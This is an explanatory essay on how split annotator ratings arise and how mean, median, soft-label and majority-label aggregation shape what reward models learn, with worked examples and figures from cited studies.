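The index is 1 when half the ratings are low and half are high, and 0 when there are no low ratings or no high ratings. The ratings 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 score 0.8. The index does not count peaks, so the population that peaks at 3 scores 0.36 and a flat population scores 0.64. It is a reasonable summary of how strongly a panel's ratings oppose each other, but a high score in a small panel can be due to chance.

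### What larger panels show

The typical error in the share of raters who choose each rating can exceed 20 percentage points with a panel of five, but is at most about five points with a panel of 100. A large panel can therefore reveal a real dip in the middle of the scale if the dip is not too shallow.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced conversations with AI systems that many people had rated for safety, with 70 to 76 ratings per conversation in one part of the dataset and 123 in the other. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos examined the bias ratings and found that most conversations were not polarised. They found many more polarised items in two datasets of online comments, which had only five or six annotators per comment.

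Part of that contrast could come from panel size, since small panels produce gaps by chance. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that annotators also had less to disagree about in DICES, because its conversations came from language models already trained to avoid unsafe speech. The datasets differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations. The comparison does show that most items in a large dataset about a sensitive subject can lack a second peak.

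Pooling ratings from several items to make up for small panels can also mislead. Suppose women find one comment toxic and men find it harmless, while the reverse is true of another comment. Each group agrees internally on each comment, but if researchers pool the ratings, each group appears divided and the difference between the groups disappears. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos demonstrate this with simulated ratings. They estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are usually enough to tell whether a difference between groups explains the disagreement.

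In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked the same 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, deliberately including many borderline prompts. Ratings varied most for prompts designed to be moderately or fairly harmful, rather than clearly harmless. But ratings with a single broad peak can also have high variance, and Li and colleagues describe the distribution of ratings as "heavily uni-modal". Individual prompts could still have two peaks, since a collection of ratings can have one peak overall even if some prompts divide people sharply.

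PluriHarms consists of borderline prompts, so it cannot show how common splits are in ordinary training data. But every annotator rated every prompt, so researchers can check whether the same people keep disagreeing. Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when they allowed the traits to interact. People's own past ratings were more informative. When GPT-4.1 used 100 of a person's ratings to predict the rest, its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it used the average annotator's ratings. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from stable differences between individuals.

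### Why annotators disagree

Even a clear split in a large panel can have several explanations. Annotators may have different values, interpret the task or use the scale differently, make mistakes, or have no settled opinion and make up an answer on the spot.

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement by reading diverging pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They developed ten categories from 100 examples in each dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 new examples from each. A pair could fall into several categories.

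| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The remaining categories concerned refusals and safety. In MultiPref, for example, 20% of the diverging pairs involved two different ways of refusing a request, while HelpSteer2 had none.

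In both datasets, style was a more common cause of disagreement than errors in the responses. One example has a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about choosing a necklace, and people can reasonably prefer either. Underspecified prompts were a more common cause than errors in MultiPref, but a slightly less common one in HelpSteer2. When a response contained an error, annotators might have disagreed because some missed it or they differed over how serious it was.

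These percentages depend on the researchers' judgement of why annotators disagreed. Two responses can differ in length without that difference causing the disagreement. The three researchers agreed moderately well about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The taxonomy gives good reason to doubt that most disagreement is error, but the exact shares are less certain.

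A split in ratings can look like a difference in values when annotators have only read the task differently. Zhang and Çöltekin describe a comment that condemns men who use insulting words for their girlfriends. Three annotators marked it as not offensive and two as offensive. Some may have judged the commenter's intention and others the quoted insults, without disagreeing about how men should treat women.

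*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses the year of Malaysia's independence, for which an annotator might accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. In the study, three Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or unacceptable. At least two responses had majority support for 79% of the prompts. If the participants had been forced to choose a single winner, they might have seemed to disagree even when they found the same responses acceptable.

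Ratings can also split because annotators use the scale differently, even when they agree on which responses are better. For example, a strict annotator may rate every response two points lower than a lenient one, though both rank the responses in the same order.

### What repeated ratings can reveal

Suppose two populations of annotators are each split evenly between rating a response 5 and rating it 1. In the first, each person has a firm opinion. In the second, nobody has an opinion and everyone picks 1 or 5 at random. The first round of ratings would look the same in both, however many people took part. If the same annotators rated the response again, nobody in the first population would change their rating, but about half of those in the second would.

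Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people from 75 countries. They found 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 57% of the cases showed no real preference. They attributed another 32% to preferences formed on the spot, where annotators could reasonably judge the response by more than one standard. These percentages do not measure how often annotators lack a settled opinion, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings.

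They also compared PluriHarms ratings for three pairs of prompts that they considered to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The rewording may sometimes have changed the meaning, but a gap that large is hard to explain as a stable view of the request.

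Ghafouri and colleagues say in their summary that dropping the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13-point figure is the difference between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

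The reported 18.6% share of changed labels appears to combine two comparisons. In simulated panels of five, 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, changed label when the panels included only the more consistent annotators. In the other comparison, which used only the less consistent annotators, 11 labels changed.

This analysis measured inconsistency by comparing how much each annotator's ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts, not by asking people the same question twice. Someone who carefully distinguished mild from severe prompts on the same topic could therefore count as inconsistent. The results show that the choice of annotators can change harm labels, but they do not establish that the excluded annotators lacked real opinions.

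Direct repetition would be a better test, though it could separate only some of the explanations for a split.

| Explanation | Would the annotator repeat the rating? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | Usually | Ratings of related items |
| Different reading of the task | Usually | Asking what the annotator thought the question meant |
| Different use of the scale | Usually | The annotator's ratings of many responses |
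| Error | Often not after a slip, but usually if it reflects a false belief | Checking the facts |
| Answer made up on the spot | Often not | Asking again in different words |

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect when annotators interpret a task differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both give consistent ratings. Clearer instructions might remove their disagreement, but would do little to resolve a real difference in values.

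A basic check for unstable answers can take little extra annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people are less likely to remember their first answer. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator.

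## Does averaging produce a score nobody gave, and is that a fault?

Averaging often produces a score nobody gave. The mean of the ratings 1, 1, 5 and 5 is 3, which none of the annotators chose. But the median is also 3, the midpoint of the two middle ratings. The median is certain to be a rating someone gave only if the number of raters is odd or the developer always picks one of the two middle ratings.

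A score that nobody gave can still be a good summary. The ratings 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 have a mean of 3.4, and few people would object to it, since every rating is within 0.6 points of it. The ratings 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 also have a mean of 3.4, but that mean is open to objection because it describes no typical annotator, and even the nearest rating is 1.6 points away.

Starting salaries of American law graduates have the same problem. *Salary Distribution Curves*, from NALP, the US association for legal careers, shows that 53% of reported salaries for the class of 2024 were between $55,000 and $100,000, while another 19% were at $225,000. Few were near the mean. A caption in a statistics textbook, Macmillan's *The Bimodal Salaries of Law School Graduates*, concludes from an earlier year's figures that neither the mean nor the median represents such data. A student who wants to know what a typical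 graduate earns should look at both peaks, but someone estimating the total pay of 1,000 graduates needs the mean, even if few of them earn it.

*DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI systems as legal advisers, applies this complaint to scoring. Three AI judges decide whether a system asked the right questions and covered the right issues, and the benchmark takes the median of their scores. If the judges give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score no judge gave. Switching to the mean would have changed about half of the question and issue scores by more than 0.05, though this does not show which rule is more accurate. When only two judges are available, the benchmark averages their scores, so 1 and 0 become 0.5, which neither judge gave.

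### Averaging scores and blending responses

Averaging actions can be a plain mistake. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, pointed out that the average of several correct values need not be correct. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, describe a robot that learns from demonstrations, some passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average direction, which leads straight into the obstacle. Their alternative first chooses which side to pass on and then works out how to move.

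Split ratings are scores for one response, so averaging them does not turn a blunt answer and a gentle answer into something in between that pleases nobody. The response's text stays the same, and the mean only determines where it ranks among the others.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two responses to the same prompt. Five annotators rate response A 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, and all five rate response B 4. B has the higher mean, 4 to 3.4, and A has the higher median, 5 to 4. Either way, the language model gives the user a response that annotators read and rated.

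The mean can still favour compromise, because a response that everybody finds fairly good often has a higher mean than one that some people love and others hate. B might be bland, but the annotators still gave it a 4, so it wins on ratings it actually received. By contrast, nobody demonstrated the robot's average route.

### When two responses deserve the same label

A response that four annotators all rate 3 and a response rated 1, 1, 5 and 5 both have a mean of 3. Once the developer replaces the ratings with that mean, the label no longer shows which response was controversial. Wang and colleagues object that a single number erases disagreement, but even they average their diffusion reward model's predicted scores when they need one number for standard RLHF. Ranking responses requires some way of weighing favourable ratings against unfavourable ones.

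Treating these two responses as equal makes sense if a two-point gain for one person offsets a two-point loss for another. That requires equal concern for each annotator and ratings that are comparable between people. *What is the general Welfare* (2025) contrasts two positions from welfare economics on such comparisons. John Harsanyi argued for adding up people's welfare, assuming that amounts of welfare can be compared between people. John Rawls argued for judging a society by the welfare of its worst-off member, which requires only that people's welfare levels can be ranked against each other.

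*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used this theory to choose statements that a group might agree on. Reward models predicted how far each participant would agree with a candidate statement, and the researchers combined the predictions into a group score. Their main results used the mean, and they said openly that they were assuming comparable scores for simplicity. They also tested other members of a family of rules in which a parameter, $\alpha$, sets how much extra weight goes to dissatisfied people. The family can be written as

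$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s score. $W_\alpha$ is then the score that would be equally good if everyone gave it. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, which ranks responses by the product of their scores.

| Rule | Everyone gives 3 | Ratings 1, 1, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ (mean) | 3 | 3 |
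| $\alpha = 1$ (product) | 3 | 2.24 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 3 | 1.67 |
| $\alpha = \infty$ (lowest score) | 3 | 1 |

Rules between the two extremes need a rating scale with a meaningful zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, the product rule ranks the split response above one that everybody rates 2. If the developer records the same ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, the split response scores 0 and ranks below the other response, which everybody now rates 1. The mean gives the same ranking on both scales.

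Equal treatment is hard to defend when a low rating is a warning of harm. Two annotators might give medical advice a 1 because it would be dangerous for people with their condition, while two healthy annotators give it a 5. The healthy pair's satisfaction doesn't make the advice safe. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) evaluates statements by how well they fit the views of the least satisfied participant. That rule would protect the two people at risk here, but it could also give a good response a low score because one annotator misread the question.

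The median gives less protection than the mean when only one rater notices a danger. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses the median of five AI jurors' scores to judge the harmfulness of medical answers. If one juror gives 0.6 and the other four give 0.1, the median is 0.1 and the mean is 0.2. *No-Harm-Jury* prefers the median because individual AI judges score erratically, so a lone high score may be a false alarm. But if that juror is the only one to notice a dangerous drug interaction, the median discards the warning.

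*No-Harm-Jury* also overstates the median's robustness to unreliable jurors. If two of the five are unreliable, the median is guaranteed only to fall within the range of the other three scores, not to equal their median as the paper claims. For example, if the reliable jurors give 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 and both unreliable ones give 1, the median of all five is 0.5, but the reliable jurors' own median is 0.1.

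Averaging can also hide a better option when the system can adapt to the user. Suppose half the annotators rate a short answer 5 and a long answer 1, while the other half do the reverse. Both answers have a mean of 3, so a third answer with a mean of 3.5 would win. But if the system asked users which length they wanted, or inferred it from the conversation, every user could get an answer they would rate 5. Averaging over users is reasonable only when the system must give them all the same answer.

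### Are the steps between ratings equal?

Even if everyone counts equally, the mean relies on equal steps between ratings, which nothing guarantees. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) explains that an ordinal scale only puts categories in order, so any numbering that preserves the order is equally acceptable and adding the numbers has no meaning.

Renumbering the rating categories can change which response has the higher mean. Suppose three annotators use a scale of 1 to 5 and rate one response 3, 3 and 4, and another 1, 4 and 4. The first has the higher mean, 3.33 against 3.00. If the five categories are numbered 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 instead, the second has the higher mean, 5.67 against 4.67. The second response has the higher median under either numbering.

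Renumbering the scale can change how the median ranks responses unless the median is an actual rating. With four raters, the median is the average of the two middle ratings. Ratings of 1, 1, 5, 5 tie with 3, 3, 3, 3 under the usual numbering, but under the other numbering the split response has a median of 5 and wins.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, measured how far people depart from equal steps when they use a rating scale. They asked people in the United States and Britain to space the categories of an 11-point life-satisfaction scale to match how they had used it. They then scored the unevenness of the spacing from 0, for equal steps, to 1, where a single step covers the whole scale. Their preferred estimate of the average was 0.174, which they describe as mildly non-linear.

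By the same measure, the numbering 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 scores 0.5, so it is far more uneven than most people's use of a scale. But a smaller distortion can also reverse the order of the two responses. The order reverses whenever the step from 3 to 4 is larger than the distance from 1 to 3. The least uneven numbering that makes them tie is roughly 1, 1.73, 2.45, 3.91, 5, which also scores 0.174. An average amount of unevenness could therefore erase the first response's lead, but only if it stretched the scale in exactly this way.

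Renumbering is therefore more likely to reverse a close result than a large lead. Kaiser and Lepinteur found a similar pattern when they re-examined published research on wellbeing. About 25% of the results would change direction under some plausible renumbering, and about 60% would if any renumbering were allowed. Life satisfaction differs from the quality of AI responses, but the gap suggests that treating ratings as pure rankings exaggerates the problem.

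Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) proved in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that, for ratings of generated text, rounding can give the worse response a higher average even when the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose three people privately value one response at 2.0 each and another at 1.1, 2.1 and 2.1, and everyone rounds up. The private values have means of 2.0 and 1.77, but the recorded ratings have means of 2 and 2.67, so the worse response gets the higher average. Such reversals happen only when the means of the private values are less than a point apart.

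A more serious problem for split ratings is that people use the same scale differently. In a study of expert aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. An annotator who mostly gives 1s and 5s has more influence on the mean than one who stays between 2 and 4, whether or not they feel more strongly.

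Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that ratings on a shared scale are safe to average only if annotators also agree on what the best and worst possible responses would be. Reference examples might create that agreement in translation, but not in open-ended writing, where there are too many kinds of good answer. Using the median doesn't remove this problem, because it still requires one person's 4 to mean the same as another's.

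### What the median leaves out

The median is stable because it ignores how far ratings are from the middle. The ratings 1, 4 and 4 have the same median as 4, 4 and 5, although one annotator hated the first response and nobody disliked the second. If ratings contain information about strength of feeling, the median discards much of it. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) calls the median a blunt tool when a scale has few categories. With five annotators and a five-point scale, the median can take only five values, while the mean can take 21.

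A blunt summary score leads to ties, which can be a problem when the aim is to choose the better response. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on language models acting as judges. They took the probability that a model assigned to each score from 1 to 9, then chose between two responses by comparing the mean, median or most likely score. A correct choice earned one point and a tie earned half a point.

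| Judge | Accuracy of mean | Accuracy of median | Ties with median | Mean's accuracy on those ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 84.6% | 17% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 73.6% | 29% | 67% |

The mean's advantage came almost entirely from breaking the median's ties, with little or no gain when the median already favoured one response. For GPT-4o, the mean chose correctly in 70% of the median's ties, while the median earned half a point for each. This adds $0.17 \times (70 - 50) = 3.4$ percentage points, the whole difference between the two rules. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 4.9 points of the 5.7-point difference.

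These were scores that a single model might have given, and they may behave differently from the ratings of several people. In a human panel, a low score might reflect strong dislike, a habit of using the ends of the scale, or an attempt to sway the result. The case for the mean depends on strong dislike being common enough to outweigh the other two.

### What annotators are for

Whether a score that nobody gave is a fault depends partly on the annotators' role. Coyne's advice on aggregation covers only yes/no labels, so the last column of this table extends it to ratings from 1 to 5.

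| Role of annotators | Coyne's view of yes/no labels | Inference for ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins for the designers | A single verdict is usually enough | Median, with designers checking wide splits |
| Evidence about a fact | A single verdict is usually enough | Median, or an estimate of the probability that the response is correct |
| Evidence about a community's views | Use the percentage | Share giving each rating, or the mean if one number is needed |
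| People with a say | Needs further moral argument, with majority rule as a starting point | Median if the majority should decide, mean if strength of feeling should count |

When annotators stand in for the designers, a 3 may be a rating that no designer would give. Suppose the designers would rate a response 5, and each annotator independently has a 70% chance of agreeing and otherwise gives a 1. The median of five ratings is correct 84% of the time, while the mean is correct only if all five agree, which happens 17% of the time. But Coyne says designers are free to overrule annotators who are standing in for them. For the few responses with the widest splits, it may be better for the designers to look at the response and do that than to use either the median or the mean.

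For factual questions, Coyne defends a single verdict with an argument that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If annotators judge independently and are each right more often than not, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The argument fails when most annotators share a false belief, so relevant expertise may matter more than the number of annotators.

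The percentage of annotators who say yes is also a poor guide to how likely a factual claim is to be true. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time and that yes and no were equally likely beforehand. The majority is then 70% likely to be right if the vote is three to two (a 60% share), 93% likely if it is four to one (80%), and 99% likely if it is unanimous (100%). A developer who wants the label to reflect confidence in a fact therefore needs to estimate the annotators' accuracy as well as count their votes.

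The objection that the mean can be a score nobody gave is weakest when developers want to learn what a community thinks. A share such as 60% can be the right answer even though each person said only yes or no. With graded ratings, though, developers can't tell from a mean of 3.4 what share of people object, so using the whole set of ratings is closer to what Coyne recommends.

If annotators have a say in the outcome, both the mean and the median can be defended as treating them equally. The mean gives each point of rating the same weight, whoever gave it. The median follows majority rule, because if everyone prefers a label closer to their own rating, no other label could beat the median of an odd-sized panel in a vote. Neither fact settles whether a strong objection should count for more than a mild one.

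Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each quality, because helpfulness, tone and accuracy raise different questions. Medication dosage calls for evidence about facts, offensiveness for evidence about community standards, and political controversy for some form of public authority. Coyne thinks style is mainly for the designers to decide, since they have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds. Zhang and colleagues found that length and formatting were among the most common apparent causes of disagreement, so a developer could settle many of the splits in existing data with a clear policy on style, although annotators may know better than the designers what users like.

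No summary statistic can make up for instructions that leave the annotator's role unclear. Coyne cites the instructions for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, which asked annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could reasonably apply company policy, personal judgement or the standards of the wider community. If two annotators rate a response 1 because they think it breaks company policy and three rate it 5 because they like it, both the mean and the median combine answers to different questions.

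## What does a reward model learn from split ratings?

A developer can train a reward model on each annotator's rating as a separate example, without first choosing a rule for aggregating the ratings. An ordinary reward model still gives each response only one score, so training has to combine the ratings. How it combines them depends on the training loss, which measures how far the model's scores are from the ratings and which training tries to minimize.

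### Squared error and absolute error

Squared error is a standard loss for ratings. If $n$ annotators give a response the ratings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the model gives it a score of $r$, the total loss is the sum of $(r - x_i)^2$. Writing each difference as $(r - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - x_i)$, where $\bar{x}$ is the mean rating, and expanding the square gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r - x_i)^2 = n(r - \bar{x})^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

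The cross terms vanish because deviations from the mean add up to zero. The last sum doesn't depend on $r$, so the loss is smallest when $r$ equals the mean. For the ratings 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, the total is $5(r - 3.4)^2 + 19.2$. The 19.2 comes from the annotators' disagreement, and no choice of $r$ can reduce it.

Training on all five ratings therefore pulls the score in the same direction as training once on their mean, and differs only in giving the response five times the weight. In HelpSteer2, where the number of annotators varies, a response with five ratings would count for more than one with three. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the corresponding result for a whole population: with enough data, a model trained with squared error learns each response's average rating, even when it has no information about who gave which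 rating.

Minimising absolute error, the sum of $|r - x_i|$, gives the median. Raising the score slightly moves it closer to every rating above it and further from every rating below it, so the loss falls as long as more ratings lie above than below. For 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, the loss at any score between 1 and 5 is $2(r-1) + 3(5-r)$, or $13 - r$, which is smallest at 5. For 1, 1, 5 and 5, the loss is 8 everywhere between 1 and 5. The median is 3 by convention, but a model trained on absolute error could learn any score in that range.

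### Votes and the Bradley-Terry loss

For comparisons, the usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose $k$ of $n$ annotators prefer response A to response B, and let $d$ be A's score minus B's. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function, the loss over the individual votes is

$$L(d) = -k\log\sigma(d) - (n-k)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr).$$

The slope of the loss is $n\sigma(d) - k$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = k/n$. The best gap is therefore $d = \log\frac{k}{n-k}$, the log-odds of the vote share. If 60% prefer A, the gap is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41.

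With a majority hard label, the loss is instead $-\log\sigma(d)$, which keeps falling as the gap $d$ grows, so the label sets no limit on the gap. The loss is about 0.51 at a gap of 0.41, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5.

| Vote | Best gap from individual votes | Best gap from the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.41 | No limit |
| 4 to 1 | 1.39 | No limit |
| 5 to 0 | No limit | No limit |

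In practice, gaps stay finite because developers stop training, penalise large scores, or have other examples that pull the other way.

Training on a soft label of 60% gives the same best reward gap as training on the individual votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that training on one randomly drawn vote at a time has the same expected loss as training on the vote shares. Drawing votes only adds noise to each training step. When raters compare two answers, the variance of that noise is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share who prefer A, so it is 0.24 for a 60–40 split and zero for a unanimous vote.

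Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also compared these methods on image classification. They scored each model by how well it predicted the full spread of human labels for an image, with lower scores better. When the model had all the available votes, soft labels scored 0.510 and random votes 0.505, a difference well within chance, while majority labels scored 0.728. When each image had only five votes, using the votes one at a time did slightly better than soft labels, scoring about 0.56 against 0.59, plausibly because five votes only roughly reflect opinion and the extra noise from using single votes makes the model less likely to fit them too closely.

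### What happens when comparisons are pooled

The log-odds result applies to one pair of responses. When annotators compare many responses, a single set of scores has to fit all the votes at once, which is sometimes impossible.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this problem as "hidden context", which is anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position in each voter's ranking.

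The slope of the loss is zero at the scores that minimise it, which means that each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. The predicted average always rises with the score, so the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. The proof assumes that developers choose pairs uniformly at random and have unlimited data.

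Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

The model gives B the highest score, although 60% of annotators think A is the best of the three. No set of scores can match all three vote shares. The fitted scores put B about 0.31 ahead of A, so the model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, when the true figure is 60%.

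If the 60% falsely ranked the responses A, C, B, the average win rate of B would fall to 40% and their favourite, A, would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of Borda count.

Averaging votes also differs from averaging ratings, because a vote does not record how much the annotator cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose three-quarters of its users are well off and rate an answer that mentions the grant 4 and an answer without it 5. The rest have low incomes and rate the two answers 5 and 1 respectively. The answer with the grant has the higher mean, 4.25 against 4.00, so a reward model trained on the ratings with squared error scores it higher. A model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scores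 the answer without the grant higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.1, because three-quarters of the users prefer that answer. The answer without the grant also has the higher median, 5 against 4.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the mean ratings from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The order learned from comparisons does match the order of the mean ratings when annotators' ratings are equally spread around their average for every response, except for some unusual distributions. Split ratings can break this condition, because opinions vary more about a controversial response than about an ordinary one.

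They also found a similar compromise in reward models trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the more harmless one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. For a model trained on both, the figure was 25.1%, roughly halfway between. The two groups of annotators were answering different questions, but the combined dataset didn't record which question each annotator had answered.

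### The case for majority labels

In the example with three responses, A would beat either of the others in a straight vote. Social choice theorists call such a response a Condorcet winner, and many of them think a voting rule should always select it. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a Bradley-Terry model does so if developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's answer before training. The model then ranks responses by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule), so A comes first with two wins.

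This is a good argument for hard labels if developers want majority rule, but it concerns only the order of the scores. The majority's answers in this example don't contradict each other, so the gaps between scores have no limit. As Halpern and colleagues warned, the size of the gaps can greatly affect what the language model later produces.

The result also assumes that developers know what the majority thinks. Suppose the same five annotators rank A, B and C. Majority labels put A first if at least three annotators belong to the 60%, which happens 68% of the time. Training on individual votes puts B first unless at least four do, so B wins 66% of the time. Each method therefore misses its own target about a third of the time, and neither is clearly more reliable.

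Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A reward model trained on either kind of label would then give all three responses the same score.

Xiao and colleagues use a related theorem to explain why RLHF works well even though its usual loss follows Borda count. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair, which they consider realistic because extra annotators cost more. The recorded vote on each pair is then unanimous, and the model ranks the Condorcet winner first if the recorded answers contain one.

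However, one annotator's answer is weak evidence of what most people prefer. Suppose a different random annotator judges each pair in the example with A, B and C. A is then the Condorcet winner in the recorded answers only 36% of the time. B is the winner 40% of the time, and the answers form a cycle the other 24% of the time. The theorem guarantees that the model matches the recorded answers, but those answers often differ from what most people prefer.

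### Why learning across responses changes the result

So far, we have assumed that each response's score can be fitted separately. A real reward model calculates its scores from the text, so training on one response also changes the scores of similar ones. It may learn, for example, that people tend to like detailed answers to medical questions. A model that generalises in this way combines labels from many responses instead of just reproducing memorised ones.

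Suppose a dataset contains many responses that the model can't distinguish, and 60% of the population would rate each of them 5 and the rest 1. A different panel of five rates each response. Some panels have a mean of 2.6, others 3.4 or 4.2, but over many panels these means average out to 3.4, the population mean.

About 68% of the panels have a median of 5, and the other 32% have a median of 1. If the developer trains on those medians with squared error, the model learns their average, 3.73, which differs from both the population mean of 3.4 and the population median of 5.

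Training on majority labels with the Bradley-Terry loss has a similar effect. If 60% of people prefer one kind of response to another, the majority of a five-person panel prefers it 68% of the time. The model therefore learns a gap of 0.77, the log-odds of 68%, rather than 0.41, the log-odds of 60%. The gap no longer grows without limit, because some panels have the opposite majority.

| Share giving 5, or preferring A | Score from panel means | Score from panel medians | Gap from individual votes | Gap from majority of five |
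|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 3.4 | 3.73 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 4.35 | 0.85 | 1.64 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 4.77 | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 4.97 | 2.20 | 4.75 |

The reward gap learned from majority labels depends on how many annotators label each comparison. When 60% of the population prefers one response, the gap is 0.61 with three annotators, 0.77 with five and 1.70 with 25. Two developers who sampled the same population could train models with very different gaps just because one hired more annotators per comparison.

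With enough similar responses, a reward model averages out much of the error in individual panels, whether the developer uses the panel mean or the panel median as the label. The mean's steadiness is therefore a weaker reason to choose it. The choice then matters mainly because it changes the value the model learns to predict. Under squared error, a model trained on panel means learns the population mean, while one trained on panel medians learns a mixture of the population median and mean.

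A developer who wants the population median would do better to keep the individual ratings and change the loss to absolute error. In the example, 60% of all ratings are 5s, so the model would learn a score of 5 even if many panels had a median of 1.

### How reward models score disputed pairs

If averaging works as the theory suggests, a reward model trained on every annotator's answer should give one response a high probability when annotators agree and a probability closer to 50% when they disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained one set of Bradley-Terry models on aggregated labels and another on every annotator's answer, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They then measured the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, where 50% means it scored both responses equally.

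| Test pairs | MultiPref, aggregated | MultiPref, all answers | HelpSteer2, aggregated | HelpSteer2, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Preferences diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Training on all the answers made the models less decisive, as the theory predicts, but by about as much for agreed pairs as for disputed ones. On MultiPref, agreed pairs ended up at 67% and disputed pairs at 66%. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides had slightly larger gaps than the other disputed pairs, though one would expect smaller gaps from a model that detected disagreement.

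The 66% is reasonable for a disputed pair, since a three-to-one vote would justify 75% and a two-to-two vote 50%. The larger error is on agreed pairs, where averaging also produced middling scores although the prediction should have been much closer to 100%.
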